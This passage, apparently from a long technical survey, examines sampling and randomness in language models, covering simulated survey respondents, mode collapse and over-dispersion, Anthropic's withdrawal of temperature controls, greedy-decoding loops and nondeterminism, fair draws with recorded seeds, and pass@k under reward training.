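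*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that a model relying on an outside generator has only memorized the vocabulary of probability, and proposes a prompt that has the model do the arithmetic itself. Whether the model does the arithmetic may matter for understanding what models can do, but a user who wants a fair draw has no reason to care which part of the system makes it.

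### Simulated surveys

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, a practice known as silicon sampling. They give the model a short description of a person, ask a survey question, and repeat this with many descriptions to estimate how the public would answer. If 60 per cent of every group favors a policy but the model always gives each group's most common answer, the estimated support will be 100 per cent.

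Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using 100 personas that specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. For 100 combinations of question and persona, they repeated the question 50 times, and in 57 of them GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. Each persona stands for a group whose members disagree, so its answers should vary even though a real person might repeat the same one.

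| Method | Average distance from the human answers |
|---|---|
| One answer from each persona | 0.46 |
| The same, with personas matched to the actual respondents | 0.48 |
| One answer from each persona, with varied prompts | 0.36 |
| One request for the whole distribution | 0.22 |

Asking for the distribution cut the error by more than half, but at a distance of 0.22, over a fifth of the answers were still in the wrong place. It also did better than the personas (0.34 compared with 0.49) on the 25 questions where the model's descriptions were least accurate.

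Simulations that need a separate answer from each persona can use the third method, which shuffles the answer options, rewords the question and moves the persona within the prompt. Some of its gain could come from noise, since almost any extra variation improves on a collapsed result. But the differences between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to those in the Pew data, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, and noise alone would be unlikely to cause that.

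In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for the probability that a traveler would fly to each of 300 American airports. Each model's top choices stabilized after a few repeated requests, but the models disagreed widely. Even Llama models of different sizes had the same top five destinations in fewer than 13 per cent of cases. At most one of these conflicting distributions can be right, so a consistent answer from one model is weak evidence that it matches the public's choices.

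### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some later models do better. Jang and colleagues repeated several of their tests on five other models. The table gives the results for random numbers and for the 70/30 request.

| Model | Most common number from 1 to 100 | Its share | Share of the most common answer when the request was 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 77% |
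| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 | 89% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers in 200 requests, compared with GPT-4o's 15, but a fair draw would have given many more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the number 47 every time. All five newer models reproduced the requested proportions almost perfectly when asked for a list.

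In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar differences among seven models. They wrote 200 tasks, half text and half image, each with equally good options, and ran each task 50 times at temperature 1.0. Their randomness index is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum, so 1 is an even split and 0 is the same answer every time. For two options, a 90/10 split scores 0.47. These are the results on the text tasks.

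| Model | Index in English | Index in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The language of the prompt made a large difference for some models. GPT-5.1 chose heads in 84 per cent of coin flips when prompted in English but 54 per cent in Chinese. A developer who checks a model's randomness in one language can't assume it holds in another.

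Zheng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are less random, but they tested only seven models, and GPT-5.4 was more random than GPT-4o. They also told the models to give only the final choice. A model that reasons first or runs code might do better.

### Models that vary too much

A model can also produce more variety than people do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. If the target is a 70/30 split between answers A and B, two answers match 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent, of the time. The collision ratio is the model's match rate divided by the target's. A model that always answers A has a ratio of 1.72, and one that splits its answers evenly has a ratio of 0.86. Ratios above 1 indicate too little variety, and those below 1 indicate too much,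 or over-dispersion.

A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the answers are right, because a model that answers A 30 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent also has a ratio of exactly 1.

They tested four small chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three large opinion surveys. Before further tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth had a median close to 1. They then trained each model on real respondents' answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio was within 10 per cent of 1 on every survey. Training on small amounts of data could move the ratio further from 1. The median for the model that started closest to 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling back towards 1.

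On programming problems, both Qwen models were more varied than people and both Gemma models were less varied. The median ratios, based on structural similarity between programs, ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Training on human solutions moved all four models' ratios closer to 1. However, the human programs had all passed the problems' tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from wrong answers.

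Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the model's and the target's matching rates is at most

√KL(target ‖ model)

If this divergence is 0.01, the matching rates can differ by at most 0.1. Supervised training reduces it, so enough examples from the right population must eventually bring the variety close to the target.

Random errors during training tend to reduce the variety of a model's answers. Suppose the target is 50/50, and half of all training runs end at 70/30 while the other half end at 30/70. The runs are right on average, but two answers from the same run match 58 per cent of the time instead of 50. A model that starts out too even can give answers that are too varied until it learns which ones are common.

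This result is compatible with the damage supervised tuning did to OLMo-2. Skobelev and colleagues trained on many people's answers to the same questions, whereas ordinary tuning data is more likely to contain one good answer per prompt. The variety of the examples probably matters more than whether the training method uses a reward.

### Similar answers from different models

Switching between models may add little variety, because different models tend to give similar answers to the same request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and drew 50 answers to each from each of 25 models, at temperature 1.0 with a top-p cutoff of 0.9. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases.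 Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82.

Jiang and colleagues give a baseline of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. But two answers to the same request will share a topic and probably a style, even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed many of the original answers and found that pairs with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all same-request pairs in one of the original experiments. The models do seem to repeat ideas, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

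Reward models may contribute to the repetition by scoring one answer higher than others that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores agreed less with the human averages when the answers were similar in quality. Part of this drop is statistical, because correlations tend to shrink when the range of quality is narrow.

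Counting ideas shows repetition more clearly than similarity scores do. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The figure was 90.2 per cent for 43 of the models in the original study. Over 12 topics, asking for something original reduced the share of the most common idea from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that the researchers could classify, but it did not reliably increase the number of different ideas.

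Neither study includes a human comparison, so it remains unclear whether these models are less varied than people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and many people would probably choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers, but discarded the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

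## Temperature settings in deployed models

Developers might raise the temperature to get more varied answers or set it to zero to get fixed ones. Anthropic no longer allows either on its newest Claude models. Since April 2026, its API has returned an error when a request to a new Opus model sets a non-default temperature. The same rule applies to top-p and to top-k, which limits sampling to the k most probable tokens.

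### How Anthropic withdrew the controls

Anthropic first changed its defaults, then restricted the settings, and finally removed them. The table draws on Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) for the early steps and on its *Claude Platform* (2026) and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) for most of the later ones.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 24, 2025 | New prompts in the Console, a web tool for developers, start at temperature 1 instead of 0, to match the API |
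| May 22, 2025 | The default top-p falls from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models |
| August 5, 2025 | Opus 4.1 accepts a temperature or a top-p value, but not both |
| April 16, 2026 | Opus 4.7 rejects non-default values of temperature, top-p and top-k |
| May 28, 2026 | Opus 4.8 launches with the same rule |
| July 24, 2026 | Opus 5 launches with the same rule |
| August 20, 2026 | Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library drops the three settings |
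| October 7, 2026 | Haiku 5.5 launches and can reject all three |
| November 9, 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launch, and developers must leave out all three |

Anthropic said that it lowered the default top-p to improve answers and reduce errors in tool calls, the instructions a model uses to operate other software. A single wrong token can break a tool call, though it rarely ruins an essay. Even a small change in the cutoff can matter because the risk adds up over many tokens. If the tokens that only the new cutoff excludes hold 0.9 per cent of the probability at each of 50 positions in an answer, the old cutoff left a 36 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them.

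Developers who use OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, may not notice that the settings are gone, because it ignores them for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 instead of returning an error (OpenRouter, 2026). A researcher who used the service to compare temperatures of 0 and 1 on these models would get outputs at the default temperature both times.

The rule seems to hold for all of Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic's *Migration guide* applies it to Opus 4.7 and later models, which should include Opus 5.5. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the settings, as on Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5.5 probably keeps Sonnet 5's restriction, because Anthropic listed five ways that Sonnet 5 code could break on Sonnet 5.5, and none involved sampling. Some older models, including Sonnet 4.6, still accept the settings.

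Unless Anthropic has changed its defaults since 2025, the newest Claude models sample at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.99, and customers cannot switch them to greedy decoding. A company cannot impose this restriction on a model whose weights it has published, because whoever runs the model chooses the decoding method.

### What might explain the rule

Alongside the rule, Anthropic recommends guiding the model with prompts and adds that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. The second remark is only about using the setting to get repeatable outputs, and doesn't explain why a developer should be unable to choose 0.7.

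One possible reason is that the newest models reason at length before they answer, and an unusual temperature could disrupt the reasoning. In May 2025, Anthropic already limited top-p to values between 0.95 and 1 for requests that used reasoning. But Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 skip the reasoning step unless a developer asks for it, and they reject the settings either way. Anthropic may have simplified the rule out of concern for reasoning, but that concern cannot make the restriction technically necessary for every request.

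Another possible reason is Anthropic's text watermark, a statistical pattern that lets software recognize the model's writing. According to Raschka, a secret key and the preceding tokens produce a pseudorandom score for each candidate token, and the decoder favors candidates with better scores. This requires some freedom in the choice of tokens. If Ash and Pebble each have a probability of 0.5, the key can influence which one is drawn, but at temperature zero there is no random draw. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older models may not reliably carry the watermark when a request changes the temperature, top-p or top-k.

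The timing makes it doubtful that Anthropic originally removed the settings because of the watermark. It removed them from Opus 4.7 in April 2026, before the European Union's requirement that providers mark AI-generated content took effect on August 2. Anthropic could have been preparing for the requirement, but that is a guess. The watermark does give the company a reason to keep the restriction now.

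A watermark can also reduce variety. If the key alone determined every choice, two users with the same preceding tokens would always get the same next token, even when the policy gave several tokens a reasonable probability. Anthropic says its method has no practical effect on the quality or content of answers. A test for reduced variety would have to compare answers to the same prompt, because a pattern that looks random within one text could still repeat across users.

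### What developers lost

Losing the temperature setting limits variety less than it seems to. No temperature that OpenAI allows would have corrected GPT-4o's answers to the 70/30 requests, and a program can draw from a list without one.

Prompting is a poor substitute for greedy decoding. A prompt can make one answer more probable, but it cannot change the decoding method. If an answer has a probability of 0.7, sampling will still produce a different one 30 per cent of the time.

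A developer can get closer to a fixed answer by sampling several times and returning the most common result. If one of two possible answers has a probability of 0.7, a majority of five samples gives that answer 84 per cent of the time. This takes five requests instead of one, but it usually picks the most probable answer, which greedy decoding can miss because it works one token at a time. The method works only when a program can recognize that two samples give the same answer, which is easy for a yes or no and hard for an essay.

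Storing the first answer and returning it whenever the same request arrives takes less compute than generating a new one, and it repeats the text exactly. This suits a help page with a few hundred standard questions. It doesn't help with a long conversation that will never recur word for word, and if the first answer is bad, the system keeps returning it until somebody removes it.

### Why greedy decoding can repeat itself

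Some developers may want to avoid greedy decoding because it can trap a model in a loop. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* described the feedback that causes these loops in 2019. A model predicts text partly by continuing patterns in what it has already written, so each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable continuation, so it cannot leave the loop once that continuation is the repeated phrase.

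A simple model shows how the temperature matters. Suppose that each time the model finishes a phrase, it starts the phrase again with probability q and otherwise moves on to something new by way of a single alternative token. Once it starts the phrase, it always finishes it. At temperature T, the average number of further repetitions before the model moves on is

( q / (1 − q) )^(1/T)

The table gives the result for several values of q.

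| Probability of repeating, q | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 2.3 | no end |
| 0.80 | 4 | 16 | no end |
| 0.95 | 19 | 361 | no end |

Lowering the temperature helps the model avoid repetition when q, the probability of repeating the phrase, is below one half, but makes the loop longer when q is above one half. In practice, q rises with each repetition, so a phrase that starts near one half can soon reach the value in the bottom row. Sampling at temperature 1 does not fully solve the problem, since 19 further repetitions would still spoil an answer.

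Modern chat models are less likely than the models of 2019 to get stuck in a loop in a short reply, but long reasoning brings the problem back. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning has 40 times as many positions at which a loop could start as one that writes 500. Reasoning also contains phrases that can lead to repetition, such as a proposal to check the last step again. If the check leads back to the same step and the same proposal, a model using greedy decoding will repeat the check until it reaches the length limit.

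Greedy decoding also makes retries useless, because a second attempt will usually get stuck in the same place as the first.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

The word "usually" is necessary because greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt. Token selection is not random, but the token scores can change slightly between runs.

The changes come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, adding the first 0.004 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

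A language model adds thousands of products to calculate each score. Providers process many users' requests together in batches to use the hardware efficiently, and the fastest way to divide up the additions can depend on the batch size. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a user's scores. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, distinguish this variation from token sampling. Besides batches, they list numerical precision, model version changes, and request routing. Another cause is the load on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks.

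Such changes matter under greedy decoding only when two tokens are nearly tied. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighboring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Suppose that in a quiet hour Ash has a score of 20.125 and Pebble 20.000, which gives Ash 53 per cent of the probability that the two share. In a busy hour, rounding reverses the scores and Pebble gets the 53 per cent. Greedy decoding switches from always Ash to always Pebble, although the policy has hardly changed. (Serving systems often calculate the final scores more precisely than this, so most real shifts are smaller.)

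Every later token depends on the one that changed, so a single reversal can lead to a different answer. Longer outputs contain more near-ties. If one position in 5,000 is close enough for rounding to matter, a 200-token answer has a 4 per cent chance of containing such a position, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning have an 86 per cent chance.

Sampling can be reproducible too. Decoders draw tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. In Hydari and Iqbal's formal model, the output is a fixed function of the model's weights, the context, the decoding rule, the generator's state and the numerical environment.

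With a fixed seed, sampling is more stable than greedy decoding at the near-tie between Ash and Pebble. The decoder picks a token according to where a random number falls between 0 and 1. If Ash's share drops from 53 to 47 per cent, the sampled choice changes only when that number is between 0.47 and 0.53, about 6 per cent of the time, while the greedy choice always changes. However, sampling has a small chance of changing at every position where the probabilities shift, while greedy decoding doesn't change where one token is clearly ahead, so neither is always more stable.

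Providers can remove batch effects by using routines that add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These routines are slower because they don't use the fastest arrangement for each size. Customers of a managed service can't make this change themselves, and setting a seed usually doesn't remove the variation either. Hydari and Iqbal note that organizations that host their own models may be able to control some of the routines, the model version and the batching.

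Identical token choices would still not guarantee identical behavior in agents, which take actions through other software. Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a customer-support agent that can look up accounts, check refund eligibility, issue credits and pass cases to a person. Given the same message, the agent might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account first in another and recommend handing the case over in a third. One different token can cause these differences, but so can a database that has changed since the last run or a request that timed out. To replay a case, the operator has to save the prompt, the retrieved documents, the list of tools and the tools' replies.

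### Treating identical requests alike

The support agent also shows why someone might want a fixed answer. Suppose two customers with the same complaint and purchase history ask for a refund, and the agent's policy approves such requests 70 per cent of the time. Under sampling, there is a 42 per cent chance that only one of them gets a refund. The company could give the customer who was refused no reason for the difference except the random draw. A refund under a published rule is an entitlement, so everyone who qualifies should get one.

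Greedy decoding guarantees equal treatment only for requests that are identical to the last character. Suppose two customers ask for a refund, one writing "broken" and the other "damaged", and the model's probability of approving is 0.51 for the first and 0.49 for the second. Greedy decoding approves the first and refuses the second every time. Sampling gives them almost the same chance of approval, but it may still approve one and refuse the other. Neither method is acceptable for deciding refunds. An ordinary program should apply the company's rule, and the model should only extract the facts needed to apply it.

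A fixed answer is also easier to audit. If a greedy system gave the same answer every time, a reviewer could read one answer to each of a thousand standard questions and know what customers would see. A sampled system might give a harmful answer to one of those questions 1 per cent of the time, and a reviewer would need to read about 300 sampled answers to that question to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harmful answer. Variation from batching weakens this advantage but doesn't remove it, because most short answers will contain no near-tie.

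A reviewer auditing why a customer got no refund needs the request, the documents given to the model and the model's answer. A complete log provides these at any temperature. Without a log, rerunning the model with greedy decoding might not reproduce the original answer.

### Avoiding the same mistake everywhere

The case for varied answers is strongest when many people depend on one model. Suppose 3,000 small companies ask which of three equally good software libraries to use, and one of the three has an undiscovered flaw. If the model always recommends the same library, there is a one in three chance that all 3,000 companies are exposed and a two in three chance that none are. If the model instead picks at random for each company, with equal odds for each library, about 1,000 companies are exposed whichever library has the flaw. The expected number of exposed companies is the same either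 way.

The difference matters when harm grows faster than the number of failures. If the companies can cover for one another, losing all 3,000 might do far more than three times the harm of losing 1,000. Spreading out faults that do not interact in this way, such as dull slogans, has little value. It can even make things worse, because a flaw that affects everyone is likely to be noticed sooner, and one correction then fixes it for everyone.

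The argument also applies to scarce goods. Suppose ten employers use the same model to fill one interview slot each, and the same two applicants apply to all ten. They are equally qualified, but the model scores the first applicant 0.01 higher. If every employer picks the top score, the first applicant gets all ten interviews. If each employer instead chooses independently at random with even odds, each applicant gets five interviews on average, and the second applicant's chance of getting none is 1 in 1,024. No employer loses anything by choosing at random, as long as the 0.01 gap is noise.

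Always choosing the top score is objectionable here because the choice is repeated. An applicant who loses one arbitrary tie-break is harmed little, with nine other employers left to try, but if all ten break the tie the same way, an arbitrary preference shuts the applicant out entirely. The case for a draw is therefore strongest when one model makes many decisions about the same people. It is weak when the scores reflect a real difference in qualifications, and a draw should not include anyone who lacks an essential qualification.

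None of this supports random answers to questions of fact, where sampling only adds errors. If two people ask for a tax deadline, giving one of them a wrong date does not help the other. If a model always gives the more probable date and that date is wrong, everyone who asks gets the same wrong answer. The model should address this by telling users that the date is uncertain or by looking it up.

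### A draw that can be checked

A developer can get much of the benefit of both approaches by running the draw outside the model. In the interview case, the model would list the qualified applicants, and a program would pick one using a recorded seed. An auditor could then rerun the draw and confirm that nobody had repeated it until a favorite won. Someone who saw the list before choosing the seed could pick one that selects a favorite, so the employer should fix the seed first, perhaps by taking it from a public lottery result.

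For ordinary requests, the program could calculate the seed from the user's account number and the text of the request. Different users would get different kitten names, but a user who repeated the request would get the same name. This would also stop people from repeating a request until they get the answer they want.

A calculated seed doesn't help when a user asks again because they disliked the first name, so the program would need to count the requests and change the seed when the user wants something new. The program also needs to record both the list and the seed, since the model may produce a different list the next day, and the same random number would then correspond to a different name.

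## Testing a model by its top answer or by many draws

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a test question with probability 0.51 and one wrong answer with probability 0.49. Always choosing the more probable answer scores 100 per cent on this question, while sampling averages 51 per cent. If an update to the model shifts each probability by 0.02, so that the wrong answer becomes more probable, the first score falls to 0 and the second to 49 per cent.

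Over a benchmark, such jumps partly cancel if they go in both directions but add up if an update pushes them all the same way. If a tenth of the questions are this close and the update raises the right answer's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 on every one, the top-answer score rises by 10 points and the sampled score by 0.2 points.

A top-answer score is also a poor guide to how often sampling would give the right answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.2 and sixteen wrong answers have 0.05 each, the most probable answer is right, but sampling is wrong four times out of five.

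### Greedy and sampled scores on the same benchmarks

In an early comparison, *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4-Turbo and six open chat models with 6 to 34 billion parameters. They sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cutoff, running each benchmark 16 to 128 times. The scores in the table are averages over the seven models.

| Benchmark | Task | Greedy | Sampled | Models that did better with greedy | Gap between a model's best and worst sampled runs |
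|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programming | 60.3 | 44.5 | 7 | 11.0 to 27.5 |
| GSM8K | Elementary mathematics | 74.9 | 71.1 | 7 | 2.5 to 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult user requests | 32.7 | 28.9 | 6 | 2.0 to 5.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | Multiple-choice questions | 63.6 | 62.8 | 6 | 1.1 to 2.8 |
| MixEval | Mostly short factual answers | 76.5 | 75.8 | 5 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Simpler open-ended requests | 26.5 | 26.9 | 1 | 2.5 to 8.6 |

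Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on nearly every benchmark except AlpacaEval. Song and colleagues suggest that AlpacaEval differs because its requests are easier and about half of them ask for information, whereas more than half of Arena-Hard's involve code. Their results on another benchmark, WildBench, fit this explanation. Two of the three models tested scored about the same on creative tasks with either method, but all three scored 4 to 11 points lower on coding with sampling.

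The programming gap probably overstates how much models lose by choosing among good answers, because Song and colleagues sampled without a top-p cutoff to exclude unlikely tokens. The strongest model, GPT-4-Turbo, also lost the least. Sampling lowered its HumanEval score by 5.5 points, compared with 26.7 for Llama-3-8B.

The decoding method can even change which model looks better. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B narrowly beat Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lost with sampling (16.1 to 18.4). (Two of the paper's tables also disagree about Qwen2-7B's greedy score on MMLU-Redux, giving 64.4 and 61.0. With the lower figure, sampling would win for that model.)

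A single top answer can be misleading, as one GSM8K question shows. A boy pays 60 dollars for ten karate classes, and the question is how many he can miss before the cost exceeds 10 dollars per class. He has to attend six, so the answer is four. Qwen2-7B answered four under greedy decoding, but 89 per cent of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. The greedy solution reached four through faulty reasoning. It divided 60 by 10 to get a price of 6 dollars per class, then subtracted that 6 from 10 to get a number of classes. The sampled answers were therefore better evidence of how reliably the model could solve the problem.

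A later comparison, *EVALOOOP* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), found almost no difference between greedy decoding and sampling. In its test, a model writes a program, describes it in words, and writes a new program from the description, repeating this until a program fails its tests or ten rounds have passed. On a measure of how many rounds the programs survive, 13 models averaged 6.38 with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling, over five runs.

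Sampling and greedy selection can have the same average score but differ greatly on individual tasks. If the right answer has a probability of 0.51 on one task and 0.49 on another, greedy selection passes the first and fails the second, and both methods average 50 per cent. The models' outputs may also have been so concentrated that sampling usually produced the same program as greedy decoding. This is plausible because all 13 models had gone through substantial training after pretraining. Fang and colleagues suggest that the most probable tokens are often the best ones in code, but that alone would favor greedy decoding. Their result concerns survival over repeated rounds and doesn't contradict the first-attempt results on HumanEval.

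### The case against deterministic testing

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that neither testers nor providers should make identical output their main goal. They claim that testing one fixed answer per prompt hides both failures to follow instructions and abilities that emerge as models grow, weakens methods that compare several lines of reasoning, and underestimates safety risks.

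The claim about safety is the strongest. The claim about instructions conflates variation across prompts with variation across draws from the same prompt. Joshi and colleagues report that models that look perfectly reliable on standard prompts often fail when the wording or order changes. That is a good reason to test more prompts, but greedy decoding on twenty rewordings of a prompt could reveal the same weakness.

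The claim about emerging abilities is partly right. Suppose the probability of a right answer grows from 0.01 to 0.30 as models get larger, but one wrong answer always remains more likely. Greedy selection scores 0 throughout, and only sampling shows the progress. But greedy selection can also make gradual progress look sudden, because the score on a question jumps from 0 to 100 per cent when the right answer becomes the most likely one.

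For reasoning tasks, supporters of sampling point to self-consistency, a majority vote over the final answers of several sampled solutions. The vote needs solutions that differ but returns only the most common answer, so its success supports sampling the reasoning and then choosing the top answer.

The larger problem is that Joshi and colleagues treat deterministic computation as if it required a single answer per prompt. They distinguish deliberate sampling from the rounding effects that change outputs at temperature zero, but a server can remove the rounding effects and still sample with a new seed for each draw. A tester could then replay the exact draw that failed, which would help with the kind of testing they want. Fixed seeds are also compatible with the "distributional reproducibility" they propose, meaning that the frequencies of different answers stay the same from run to run.

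### Pass@k and its estimator

If each draw has a probability p of being correct, the probability that at least one of k draws is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions. Since p is unknown, a tester draws n answers to each question, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones and calculates

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Each group is a fair set of k independent draws, so the estimate is right on average.

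Suppose two of ten draws are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and 56 of them leave out both correct ones, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the formula for pass@k gives 0.67. This shortcut is too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

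A high pass@k helps a user only if something, such as unit tests or a proof checker, can pick out the correct answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra draws add little when the right answer is already the most common one. They help most on problems the model solves only occasionally.

### Whether reward training narrows what a model can solve

Training on a pass/fail reward raises pass@1, but it may lower pass@k when k is large. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with more. On one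 set of mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers the explanation that training raises the success rate on some problems towards certainty and lowers it on others. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The original model solves them with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, and training changes these to 0.90 and 0.001.

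| Attempts, k | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 50.2% |
| 16 | 77.8% | 50.8% |
| 256 | 100.0% | 61.3% |

The original model overtakes the trained one at the fifth attempt. Nearly everyone who asks only once is still better off with the trained model, unless they need the second problem solved.

Yue and colleagues tried to undo the loss by raising the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the original model's. Pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the original model's, so less varied token choice cannot be the only cause. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but sharply lowered pass@128, which is surprising because the penalty should keep the policy closer to the original model. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already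 produce but adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

#### Right answers from wrong reasoning

As the karate question suggests, a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by accident. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training. By this measure, the trained version did better at every k they tested, up to 1,024.

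The result depends on the judge. If it wrongly accepts a flawed solution once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one flawed solution in 1,024 attempts. Such errors would mostly help the original model, so they can't explain why it lost. But a judge that rejected valid solutions because they were badly written would hurt the original model more, which could explain the result.

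Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. On the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. These samples are small and the material is easy. Yue and colleagues also found the same crossover in programming, which is stronger evidence because a program that passes all its tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Guessing probably explains some of the original models' lead on mathematics, but not the whole pattern.

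#### Problems gained and lost

An average can also hide which problems changed. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their starting points question by question, using 1,024 to 16,384 attempts. ProRL, the first model in the table, was trained for an unusually long time, with several measures to keep its answers varied.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
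|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these changes are due to luck. A model that solves a problem once in n attempts on average has only a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in n, so two runs of the same model would disagree on nearly half of such problems. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses. If each of ProRL's 223 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, there would be about 112 losses, give or take 7. It had 175, far too many to be explained by chance. Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains could easily be due to chance.

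The losses are small compared with the number of problems the models still solve, and training can make those problems far easier for them. On a difficult graph-coloring task, ProRL raised first-attempt success from 12 to 96 per cent, and both the original and trained models reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, training raised first-attempt success from 4 to 28 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the original model reached 40 per cent and the trained one 30.

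Whether training has given a model a new ability also depends on how many attempts the test allows, so the question has no definite answer until someone specifies that number. A model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average has an 88 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training makes that problem easy, the ability will look new in a test with 256 attempts, while a test with 20,000 would show that the original model could already solve it.

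#### Training for too long on solved problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute much of the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model already solves. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through its data. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. The model learned early in training to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

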